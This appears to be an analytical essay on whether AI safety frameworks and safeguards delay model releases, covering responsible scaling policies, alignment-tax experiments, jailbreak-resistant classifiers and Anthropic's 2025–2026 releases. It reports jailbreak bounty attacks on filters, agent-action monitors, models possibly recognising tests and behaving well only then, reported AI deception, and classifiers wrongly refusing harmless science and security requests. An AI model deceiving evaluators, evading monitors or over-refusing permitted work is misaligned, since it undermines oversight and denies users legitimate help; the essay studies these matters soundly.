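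The leaders' statements often allow more than one reading. When Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could deploy models with dangerous knowledge "without compromising their commercial viability", he could have meant that the safeguards imposed little burden or that they made deployment possible. His statement also doesn't rule out delay, since a model released late can still be commercially viable. OpenAI's definition of safety as enabling AI's positive impacts fits the permission reading and the net-gain reading equally well, and it would be compatible with a delay of any length.

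Readers complained of something similar at the start. *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) is a defence of the frameworks by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's RSP. In the discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the debate suffered from "motte-and-bailey dynamics", in which people advance a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. The fear was that policymakers would come away with too good an impression of the policies. A listener can guard against this by asking what would count as a safeguard delaying a release, and whether that has happened.

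### The case for stopping only at a threshold

On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei presented the RSP as a middle way between two extremes, people who wanted to build and release AI as fast as possible and people who wanted to pause, either indefinitely or for a set time. He had some sympathy for pausing, but it didn't make much sense to him. The open letter that had made pausing a public issue that spring called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

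Defenders of the frameworks argued that a conditional rule avoids the unnecessary drawbacks of such a pause. METR proposed that developers halt if tests find dangerous capabilities and continue if the concerns prove overblown. In his Carnegie primer, Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers a commitment a "tripwire" and says a well-designed commitment would reduce the risk without affecting models that lack that capability.

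In the timing model, an AI model below the threshold needs no extra safeguard, so S drops out and the company releases it in month C. If a model has a one-in-four chance of crossing the threshold, and crossing it means a three-month wait, the expected delay is three quarters of a month. A six-month pause delays release by six months in either case. The defenders are right that their rule causes less delay on average, but the delay can be very long when a model does cross the threshold, which is the case the rule exists for.

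How much of the delay is needless also depends on the tests. METR attached the condition that evaluations be "sufficiently accurate", and warned that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that would catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. A false alarm makes the developer wait for safeguards it doesn't need. A developer could avoid every delay by using tests that miss real dangers, but the safeguards would then be missing when people need them.

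#### Agreement between people who expect different things

Both METR and Karnofsky valued the conditional form because people who disagree about AI could accept it. Someone who expects the dangerous capability soon will expect the commitment to bring important protections soon, while someone who thinks the capability is decades away, or will never come, can sign the same text expecting little more than some testing. Karnofsky calls this an appealing compromise.

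That is a political advantage, but it means that support for a framework is weak evidence about whether safety and speed are compatible. People can agree on the formula while disagreeing about every number in it. The sceptic signs because C, for a dangerous model, seems so far off that the safeguards will surely be ready. The worried person signs because C seems close and they want the rule to bind.

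Karnofsky belonged to the worried group. In *We're Not Ready* (2023) he put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent and wrote that in that case it wasn't realistic to have sufficient protections in time. He thought information security alone could take years to build up, and that even decades might not be enough for alignment, because it needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation. One of the framework idea's main advocates therefore rejected the no-delay reading within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That gives him a reason to favour companies' voluntary policies over a pause, but hardly a reason to say that the protections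 would be late.

METR's proposal raised the same possibility in milder language. Sufficient protection for AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of such systems, might require major scientific advances that would take a long and unpredictable time. METR wrote that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause in such circumstances, which would leave S without a date in the timing model.

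#### A pause with an end written into it

Hubinger went further and argued that the policies were pauses in a better form. He wrote that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into a framework. Calling for a "pause" without one, he argued, gave companies and governments nothing definite to adopt.

In the future Hubinger hoped for, the rules would eventually be strict. While models are weak, developers can mostly rely on capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. Once a model might be able to seize control from people, developers would need evidence that it would not try, and nobody knew how to test that reliably. Hubinger wanted developers to have to show that they understood what was going on inside such a model. If they couldn't, they would be "blocked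 on scaling" until they could, and would have to move resources from scaling to research on understanding models.

The timing model supports the last step, because moving researchers this way brings S forward and delays the next C, and both changes narrow the gap. But part of the gain comes from slower capability progress, and Hubinger was openly defending a rule that would slow it. So while his post is good evidence that a framework can be useful, it is poor evidence that one won't slow capability progress.

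He also explained why companies would agree. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies and governments are "much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than realized present value". This is probably true, but it is also a reason to doubt that companies will keep their promises. By the time a condition binds, the company has a finished model and customers waiting for it. The value it would sacrifice is now present value, so it has a strong reason to revise a promise that was easy to make.

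A reader who revisited Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 found it mostly reasonable but doubted that voluntary commitments would make any company pause alone until it had achieved broadly reasonable safety. The reader thought such policies could be pauses done right only if governments imposed them, preferably internationally. Hubinger replied that government action had been the second step of his plan. That is a fair defence of the plan, but it leaves the voluntary frameworks without the government action that was meant to make companies keep to them.

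A later commenter in the same discussion quoted an interview in which Karnofsky said that a promise to pause whatever others were doing "was never the intent" of these policies. The commenter compared this with two versions of Anthropic's policy. The first said that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. METR's original proposal partly supports Karnofsky's account, since it contained an exception for rivals, but his account fits the first RSP less well.

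### Vague thresholds and ways out

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) appeared five weeks after the first RSP and compared the new policies with ordinary risk management. Its author, Campos, who posts as simeon_c, had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first states how much risk it will accept, in terms of likelihood and severity. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until the estimates fall below the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one case of core damage in 10,000 years.

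Anthropic's policy had no such number. The policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world, and Campos objected that the word could mean a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 1,000 chance. He raised the same objection to METR's sample threshold for bioweapons, under which a model is dangerous if it lets most people with a life sciences degree do what now takes a specialist with a doctorate. He asked whether it would be fine if only 10 percent of them could. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and reaches a similar conclusion. Its top recommendations include verifiable risk thresholds.

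In the timing model, S is the date on which the safeguards are good enough. If nobody has defined "good enough", the developer can choose a definition that puts S before C. It can also decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, in which case S doesn't apply. Outsiders can't tell either case from good preparation, because the company releases the model on time and says it followed its framework. A clean record is evidence for the no-delay reading only if somebody other than the developer could have found that the safeguards were late.

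Vagueness can favour caution as well as speed, since a cautious developer could treat an unclear result as crossing the threshold and wait. Karnofsky accepts that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and describes leaving a buffer, so that safeguards become due when tests suggest a model is getting close. But Campos questioned whether even an alarming result from Anthropic's own research on biological risks would make the company stop for two years. He thought the name "responsible scaling" implied that not scaling wasn't an option.

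Precise risk limits would not make safety quick to prove, either. Campos argued that the less anyone understands a system, the harder it is to show that its risk is acceptable, and that nobody understood large AI models nearly as well as nuclear reactors. A developer that had to prove it met a one-in-10,000 risk limit might have waited many years. Campos accepted that delay, but he objected to companies hiding the conflict between safety and speed. He predicted that policymakers would accept a weak version of the policies because it was "essentially selling that there's no trade-off between capabilities and safety".

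#### The exception for rivals

Campos's other main criticism was of the clause that lets a developer continue when a less careful rival is ahead. METR had suggested it so that a framework wouldn't just slow cautious companies while reckless ones rushed ahead. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's primer describes a shorter "escape clause" for the same purpose.

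Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it nullified the commitment, because every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. He was glad that Anthropic's first policy had only a weakened version. He also doubted that having to report to the government would deter anyone, since a government that was paying attention would have stepped in before a company needed the clause.

If a developer invokes the clause, the release date goes back to C, however late the safeguards are. The developer avoids a delay by giving up the protection that would have caused it. Whether the clause is wise depends on what happens when rivals do not stop. For the compatibility claim, the clause means that a company can keep to both its framework and its schedule without having the safeguards the framework was meant to ensure.

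#### Hubinger's reply and a test in hindsight

Replying in the comments, Hubinger agreed with Campos that the existing policies were insufficient, but said this wasn't their real disagreement. He thought that enacting such policies early would make better regulation easier later, because new opportunities to legislate would come in quick succession as AI's economic impact grew. Campos thought there was too little time before the risks became serious. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post by another advocate who had worked on the idea, took a position close to Hubinger's. It argued that even preliminary policies reduced risk by creating urgency, and made a pause more likely if developers couldn't build the protections quickly enough, but that they were no substitute for regulation.

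This is again a disagreement about relative speeds, this time of legislation rather than safeguards. A weak rule is a useful start if lawmakers can improve it before a dangerous model arrives, but if they can't, the world has only the weak rule to rely on. Neither man gave an estimate of legislative speed that could settle the disagreement.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a later post on LessWrong, considers what conditions people might have written in 2020. It suggests that they would have called for a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims. According to the post, AI models have since done all or nearly all of the things on its list, and development has continued. If developers write each threshold only when the previous one is near, they can keep the next one just ahead of their current model, and S will never matter.

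The comparison is suggestive, but nobody made those promises in 2020, and a list written afterwards can easily include what happened. People may also have since learned that some of these behaviours are less dangerous in a weak model than they would have guessed. The post makes a better case for fixing thresholds early than for the claim that developers have broken their word.

### The objection that any delay costs lives

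Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, rejected the compatibility claim from the opposite side. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* gives a longer extract, in which he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI can fix. His firm was still circulating the argument on 1 January 2026, when it reposted a conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

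If Andreessen is right that even a short delay kills people, the low-cost reading fails as soon as a safeguard binds. His objection doesn't apply to a slack safeguard. He might also accept the permission reading, because a safeguard that gets a useful model released sooner would save lives by his own measure. But that assumes somebody had a good reason to withhold the model, which he would presumably dispute.

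The size of the harm depends on how closely benefits follow the release of a model. New medicines may not follow closely, given the years of regulatory approval that Amodei describes. The harm also depends on the kind of AI, since a framework that restricts models able to help make biological weapons wouldn't delay software that only drives cars. Andreessen's objection is strongest for pandemics, because a model that can help design vaccines may also be able to help make a virus, and a safeguard against the second use may well delay the first.

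He also counts only the deaths from delay and leaves out the lives that AI could just as theoretically end, an objection raised in a Fortune commentary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month of delay causes 10,000 deaths, so that three months cause 30,000. Suppose also that the safeguards guard against a disaster that would kill 10 million people, which is within the 7 to 13 million excess deaths that Karnofsky's primer cites for COVID-19. The three-month delay then saves lives on balance if the safeguards lower the chance of the disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. If they lower it by less, Andreessen is right about that delay.

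## What safeguards cost in computing, performance and time

Testing the low-cost reading requires measuring the losses that safeguards cause. Since 2021, researchers have trained models to behave safely and checked whether their scores on tests of other abilities fell. Engineers can measure how much computing a filter uses. Delays and lost customers are harder to measure, and developers publish much less about them.

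### Early experiments on the alignment tax

The usual way to measure an alignment tax is to test a model, give it safety training, and test it again. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, writes the result as

change = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is the score on reasoning tests, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model afterwards. If the change is negative, its size is the tax. If it is zero or positive, there is no tax. This definition covers only what the tests measure, so it leaves out refusals of harmless requests, the computing bill and any delay.

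*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. They worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used a mild method, either putting example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each request or training the model to behave as if the examples were there. This did not noticeably harm the large models.

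In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models became much worse at standard language tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the test gave no worked examples, and about equally well when it gave a few. The researchers called this an alignment bonus. It is less surprising given that a model fresh from its first training only continues text. Training on people's ratings teaches it to answer the question, which brings out knowledge it already had.

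Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the InstructGPT experiments in the same year, with models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. People preferred the answers of the smallest trained model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the training lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. Mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered most of the loss. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

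These results are good evidence that a developer can make a model more useful and better behaved at the same time. They are weaker evidence about safeguards against dangerous use, because raters largely rewarded helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted, since a model that refuses everything is harmless but unhelpful.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback did reduce ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the model's weights from before and after the training, but a slight loss remained. Lin's team used models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show that the tax persists in larger ones.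 The survey defines the tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but the results from Bai's two larger models contradict this.

### Reasoning models and the "safety tax"

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, became the standard kind of frontier model after these experiments. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects them. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, an openly available model that other researchers had made by further training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, to reason.

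The researchers trained the model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets, repeating the examples five times. In DirectRefusal, each example is a harmful question followed by a short fixed thought and a refusal. In SafeChain, the refusal comes after long reasoning. They then tested the trained model on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and broader mathematics problems (MATH500), and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

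| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |

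DirectRefusal made the model very safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training, leaving it worse than the model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Of two other reasoning models, DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The other, LIMO32B, lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly.

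Other developers report the opposite. Jiang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain, a dataset they made, improved reasoning on some benchmarks. DeepSeek says the final training stage of its R1 reasoning model was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Huang and colleagues cite both and say their own results contradict Jiang's. However, they used only a sample of harmful questions from SafeChain, which may explain part of the difference.

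Their procedure was also cruder than a careful developer's would be. The safety stage contained only harmful questions, with no mathematics problems to maintain the model's mathematical ability, whereas Ouyang's team had reduced its performance losses by mixing ordinary text back in. The study is therefore strong evidence that careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, but not an estimate of how much performance OpenAI or Anthropic loses. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors, which costs almost nothing.

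Researchers have since proposed many ways to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reviews several methods, including taking carefully filtered safety examples from an existing reasoning model and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. In one study it reviews, safety data with shorter chains of thought gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with how much the short DirectRefusal examples reduced accuracy. *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, trains the model on moderately difficult examples and uses rewards that a program can check. The continued proposals suggest that the tax can be reduced and that researchers don't yet consider the problem solved.

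Reasoning training raised the rate of harmful answers from 17 to 60 percent (second row of the table), and the 2026 review lists other studies in which it made models less safe. A developer that improves a model's reasoning may therefore have to repeat safety work, and it can't finish that work until the reasoning training is over. This could delay a release even if the safety method doesn't reduce accuracy.

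### What a filter adds to the bill

Filters avoid this kind of tax because they don't change the main model. But a classifier is usually a separate model, and running it on every request and answer takes additional computing. If that costs a fifth as much as producing the answers, screening everything adds 20 dollars to a computing bill of 100 dollars. If the main model cost half as much to run, the same classifier would add 20 dollars to a bill of 50, or 40 percent, so an overhead figure means little unless the main model is named.

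A classifier also stops some harmless requests. It gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower cut-off stops more attacks but also more harmless requests.

#### The first generation

Anthropic tested such a system against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model gives an answer it should refuse. Universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a field, are the main worry with weapons because a person who can't check the science needs reliable help with many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks requests and one that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying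 restricted chemicals. They then had a language model generate examples of both.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to work on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too much. In a 2025 announcement, Anthropic conceded that it often refused requests unnecessarily and used a lot of computing.

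The well-known cost figures come from a later, more lenient version, which the researchers tested automatically. It blocked over 95 percent of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and refused an additional 0.38 percent of real traffic. The 3,000 hours figure reflects the strength of the earlier system, so citing it with the 23.7 percent wrongly pairs that strength with the later system's running cost.

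#### The second generation

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* a version of the filter that needs much less computing. It first checks each exchange with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go on to a full classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The researchers calculate that, for one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

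In a month of trials on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, which explains most of the saving. If running the classifier on all traffic cost 20 dollars per 100, running it on 5.5 percent would cost 1.10 dollars.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for Anthropic's new filter at roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The old filter added 23.7 percent. The paper also gives a figure of 3.5 percent, which is the new filter's computing as a share of the old filter's, not of total computing. The two figures are consistent, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.83 percent, which rounds to 1.

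The filter refused 0.05 percent of requests during the trial month. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the first system's 0.38 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared their designs directly, their own version of the older one refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.036 and 0.038 percent, but needed far more computing power to run.

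The new system also held up better in testing. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. They had found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. A rate based on one discovery is very uncertain, and experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's staff made all these measurements, but a fall from 24 dollars to 1 is too large to be explained by how they counted, and it is the best evidence that safeguards can cost little.

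### Costs outside the benchmarks

The extra dollar covers running the filter but not developing it. The second paper has 29 authors, and 1,736 hours of attacks amount to about 43 working weeks for one person. Some of these people could otherwise have been improving models. The expense of this work doesn't grow with the number of users, so a company with large revenue may hardly notice it. But researchers and outside testers who know the field are scarce, and a release may have to wait for them.

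An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Suppose biologists send 1 percent of requests and receive half of the 50 wrongful refusals in every 100,000 requests. They would be wrongly refused on 25 of their 1,000 requests, or 2.5 percent, compared with about 0.025 percent for everyone else. This pattern may occur in practice, because Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Refusing biologists is especially harmful if the benefits of AI are supposed to include new medicines.

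The problem is harder for security workers. To repair a flaw in a program, they first have to find it and often have to show that an attack works. Attackers ask for the same things, so a filter can't tell the two groups apart from the text alone. A developer can check who its users are and give approved ones more access, but that takes time for both the developer and the users.

When a critic questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety, Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions that, as Mowshowitz paraphrases it, included "crazy aggressive bio filtering". Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had come at substantial cost. A filter that adds only 1 percent to the computing bill can still be costly if it drives away customers and blocks research. But Amodei was defending his company and had a reason to make its sacrifices look large.

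#### Data retention

A safeguard's conditions of use can also deter customers. Anthropic's ASL-3 plan requires it to review suspicious conversations afterwards, so it has to store them for a while. A hospital or law firm whose rules forbid outsiders from storing its data might be unable to use the model.

Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, may be an example. In his commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, Mowshowitz mentions "data retention issues" with Fable, which the company discusses there, as one reason Anthropic did poorly against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026. He also mentions some unpopular Claude models and a strong one from OpenAI. He doesn't say in that passage whether any safeguard requires the retention. Sales lost because of the retention are a cost of safety only if one does, and that cost would appear in neither the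 computing bill nor the refusal rate. The link is plausible but not established, and the other explanations for the poor quarter make it impossible to say how many sales were involved.

### Six percent of research computing

In one sample week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report, gives this figure along with a share of 12 percent for research that AI carried out. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

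As a rough estimate from this figure, if Anthropic had given the safety computing to capability research, that research would have had 100 units instead of 94, or about 6 percent more. Capability research would probably have sped up by less than that, because it depends on more than computing. Measured in research computing alone, safety work was not a heavy burden on Anthropic that week.

But the share of research computing is a poor measure of delay. An outside reviewer can delay a release by three weeks while using almost no computing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic called computing an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people. The share also excludes the computing used by filters that run on customers' requests.

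The 6 percent share also measures what Anthropic spent, not what adequate safety would require. Spending at that level may be enough, or it may leave out the most important safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. That suggests the share partly reflects competition. If so, citing it as proof that safety needs only 6 percent would be circular.

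Comparing companies on this measure would be difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that could support limits on the computing used to improve AI. They conclude that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure, and would rather count some harmless work as capability work than let companies relabel capability work as something else. Training on human feedback, for instance, could go in either category. Anthropic's rule counts work that served both purposes equally as capability work, but a rival could count it as safety work and report a much higher safety share for the same work.

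Anthropic doesn't disclose in its prospectus how much it spends on safety, according to Wang and Soni (2026) of Reuters. It does call its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and says it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Companies tend to make risks and burdens sound serious in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this description is still hard to reconcile with a claim that safety as a whole costs almost nothing.

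### From cheap filters to other dangers

In early 2025, Amodei claimed that Anthropic's safeguards against misuse left its models commercially viable. The classifier results support him on the amount of computing these safeguards need, and the support is stronger in 2026 than when he made the claim. The results don't support the same claim about safeguards in general, because the reasons misuse filters came to need little computing don't apply to other safeguards.

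Developers can write down in advance which instructions for making weapons a filter must block. Testers can then attack the filter as a criminal would, count how often they succeed, and compare designs that use different amounts of computing. Cunningham and colleagues could cut the computing required 40-fold from their most demanding design because they could check after each change that the protection still worked.

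This check is much less reliable if the worry is that the model has aims its developer didn't intend. According to Wang and Soni, the prospectus warns that models may be aware of Anthropic's tests and that this significantly limits how well the company can assess their safety. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would get the same score as one that is safe. Until researchers can tell the two apart, they can't know whether a method that needs fewer resources is as good as one that needs more, or whether either is good enough.

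A developer might not need to know a model's aims if it can stop harmful actions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that rules like theirs could be extended to misaligned models, and Anthropic already does something similar with its own AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time, and a monitor screened every action beforehand. It blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 out of a billion that month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers, which is not much work for a company with thousands of employees. But these counts include only what the monitors noticed, so nobody can tell from them how many harmful actions got through.

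Even the best classifier does not protect a model's weights from theft by a state, which requires separate security measures. In his review of the rewritten policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4, the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Guarding against insiders means restricting what a company's own researchers can copy, install or reach from home. Much of the burden is therefore slower research. Karnofsky expected such security to take years to build.

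## Releases that safeguards made possible

Even a burdensome safeguard can bring people the benefits of AI sooner if the developer would otherwise have withheld the model. The permission reading depends on this comparison between releasing a model with safeguards and not releasing it. The most useful cases are those where a developer's own tests gave it a reason to withhold a model, and it then released the model with new protections. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI did it with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

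### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks for such work, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. But Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold when it released it on 22 May 2025.

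Under the policy, this uncertainty was enough to require stronger protections. Anthropic nevertheless called the step precautionary in its announcement, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. For the permission reading, the rule matters more than the word "precautionary", because if the safeguards hadn't been ready, Anthropic would have had to finish ruling out the danger, wait for the safeguards, or change its policy. Under the same rule, Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with only ASL-2 protections on the same day as Opus 4, because Sonnet 4's gains on the weapons tests were more modest.

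For Opus 4, Anthropic added the classifiers described in the previous section, which at first covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring backed them up, and vetted users could get exemptions. Outside attackers and other testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it knew how to fix. The company also put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data made them slow to copy. If, hypothetically, the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days.

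With these protections in place, anyone could use Opus 4, and the filters blocked only a narrow class of requests. Anthropic's announcement mentions no delay. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the company had decided to give its next most advanced model the protections whether or not tests showed that it needed them. It ran an early round of its bug bounty with the new filters on the older model, so attackers could start testing them before Opus 4 came out. Karnofsky had recommended this kind of early preparation, and it seems to have worked.

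#### Two rules that changed first

Anthropic revised its 2023 safety policy before releasing Opus 4. The original promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3, so that the next set of rules would exist before they were needed. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic had just announced that Opus 4 didn't require that level.

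An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024 the company had redefined the levels as sets of increasingly strict safeguards, and it no longer required itself to define the next level in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had originally also promised to have "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model is approaching the next level, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board has to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

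Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website, and Obsolete corrected its article to say so. The thresholds are useful even without the tests. But designing the tests was the part of the promise most likely to take time before training, and Anthropic no longer had to do it. Nobody has shown that the original rule would have delayed Opus 4. Still, a company can comply fully with its policy by removing commitments it has not carried out.

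The second change came eight days before the release. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates, version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and under it the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. In the announcement on 22 May, Anthropic said it would keep improving protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". This suggests, but does not prove, that the company might not have met the older standard in time.

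The narrower standard is defensible because the ASL-3 threshold concerns amateurs and small groups, who are unlikely to have an accomplice among Anthropic's engineers. But in the timing model, Anthropic brought S forward at least partly by lowering the standard its safeguards had to meet. The release is therefore good evidence that filters can allow public access to a model that might help make weapons, but weaker evidence that the original framework was compatible with the original schedule.

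### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In its next major case, Anthropic did hold a model back. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, mainly because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, including in major operating systems and web browsers, without human guidance.

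In one test, Anthropic gave its models 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into an attack that ran the attacker's code. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could use only one of the underlying flaws, and did so unreliably. Mythos Preview reliably identified the most useful flaws and could use four. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so it overstates how easily the model could attack a real user. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly secured networks from start to finish.

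Anthropic did much more than the RSP required. The policy, which the company had rewritten by then, required it to publish an explanation of how a significantly more capable model affected its latest risk report. Anthropic assessed the model's potential to help make known chemical and biological weapons, to help make new ones, to act against its developers' intentions, and to automate research. It judged that catastrophic risk remained low. Cyberattacks weren't one of the categories. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that withholding the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

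The clearest case of a developer refusing a general release is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and Anthropic made that decision outside its written safety framework. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for security work. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block exchanges, because a filter that stopped the model from writing attacks would also have stopped the organisations from testing their own defences.

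| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic made an early Mythos Preview available internally, after a 24-hour alignment review | Staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls | No customers |
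| 26 June | The government approved a partial return of Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July |

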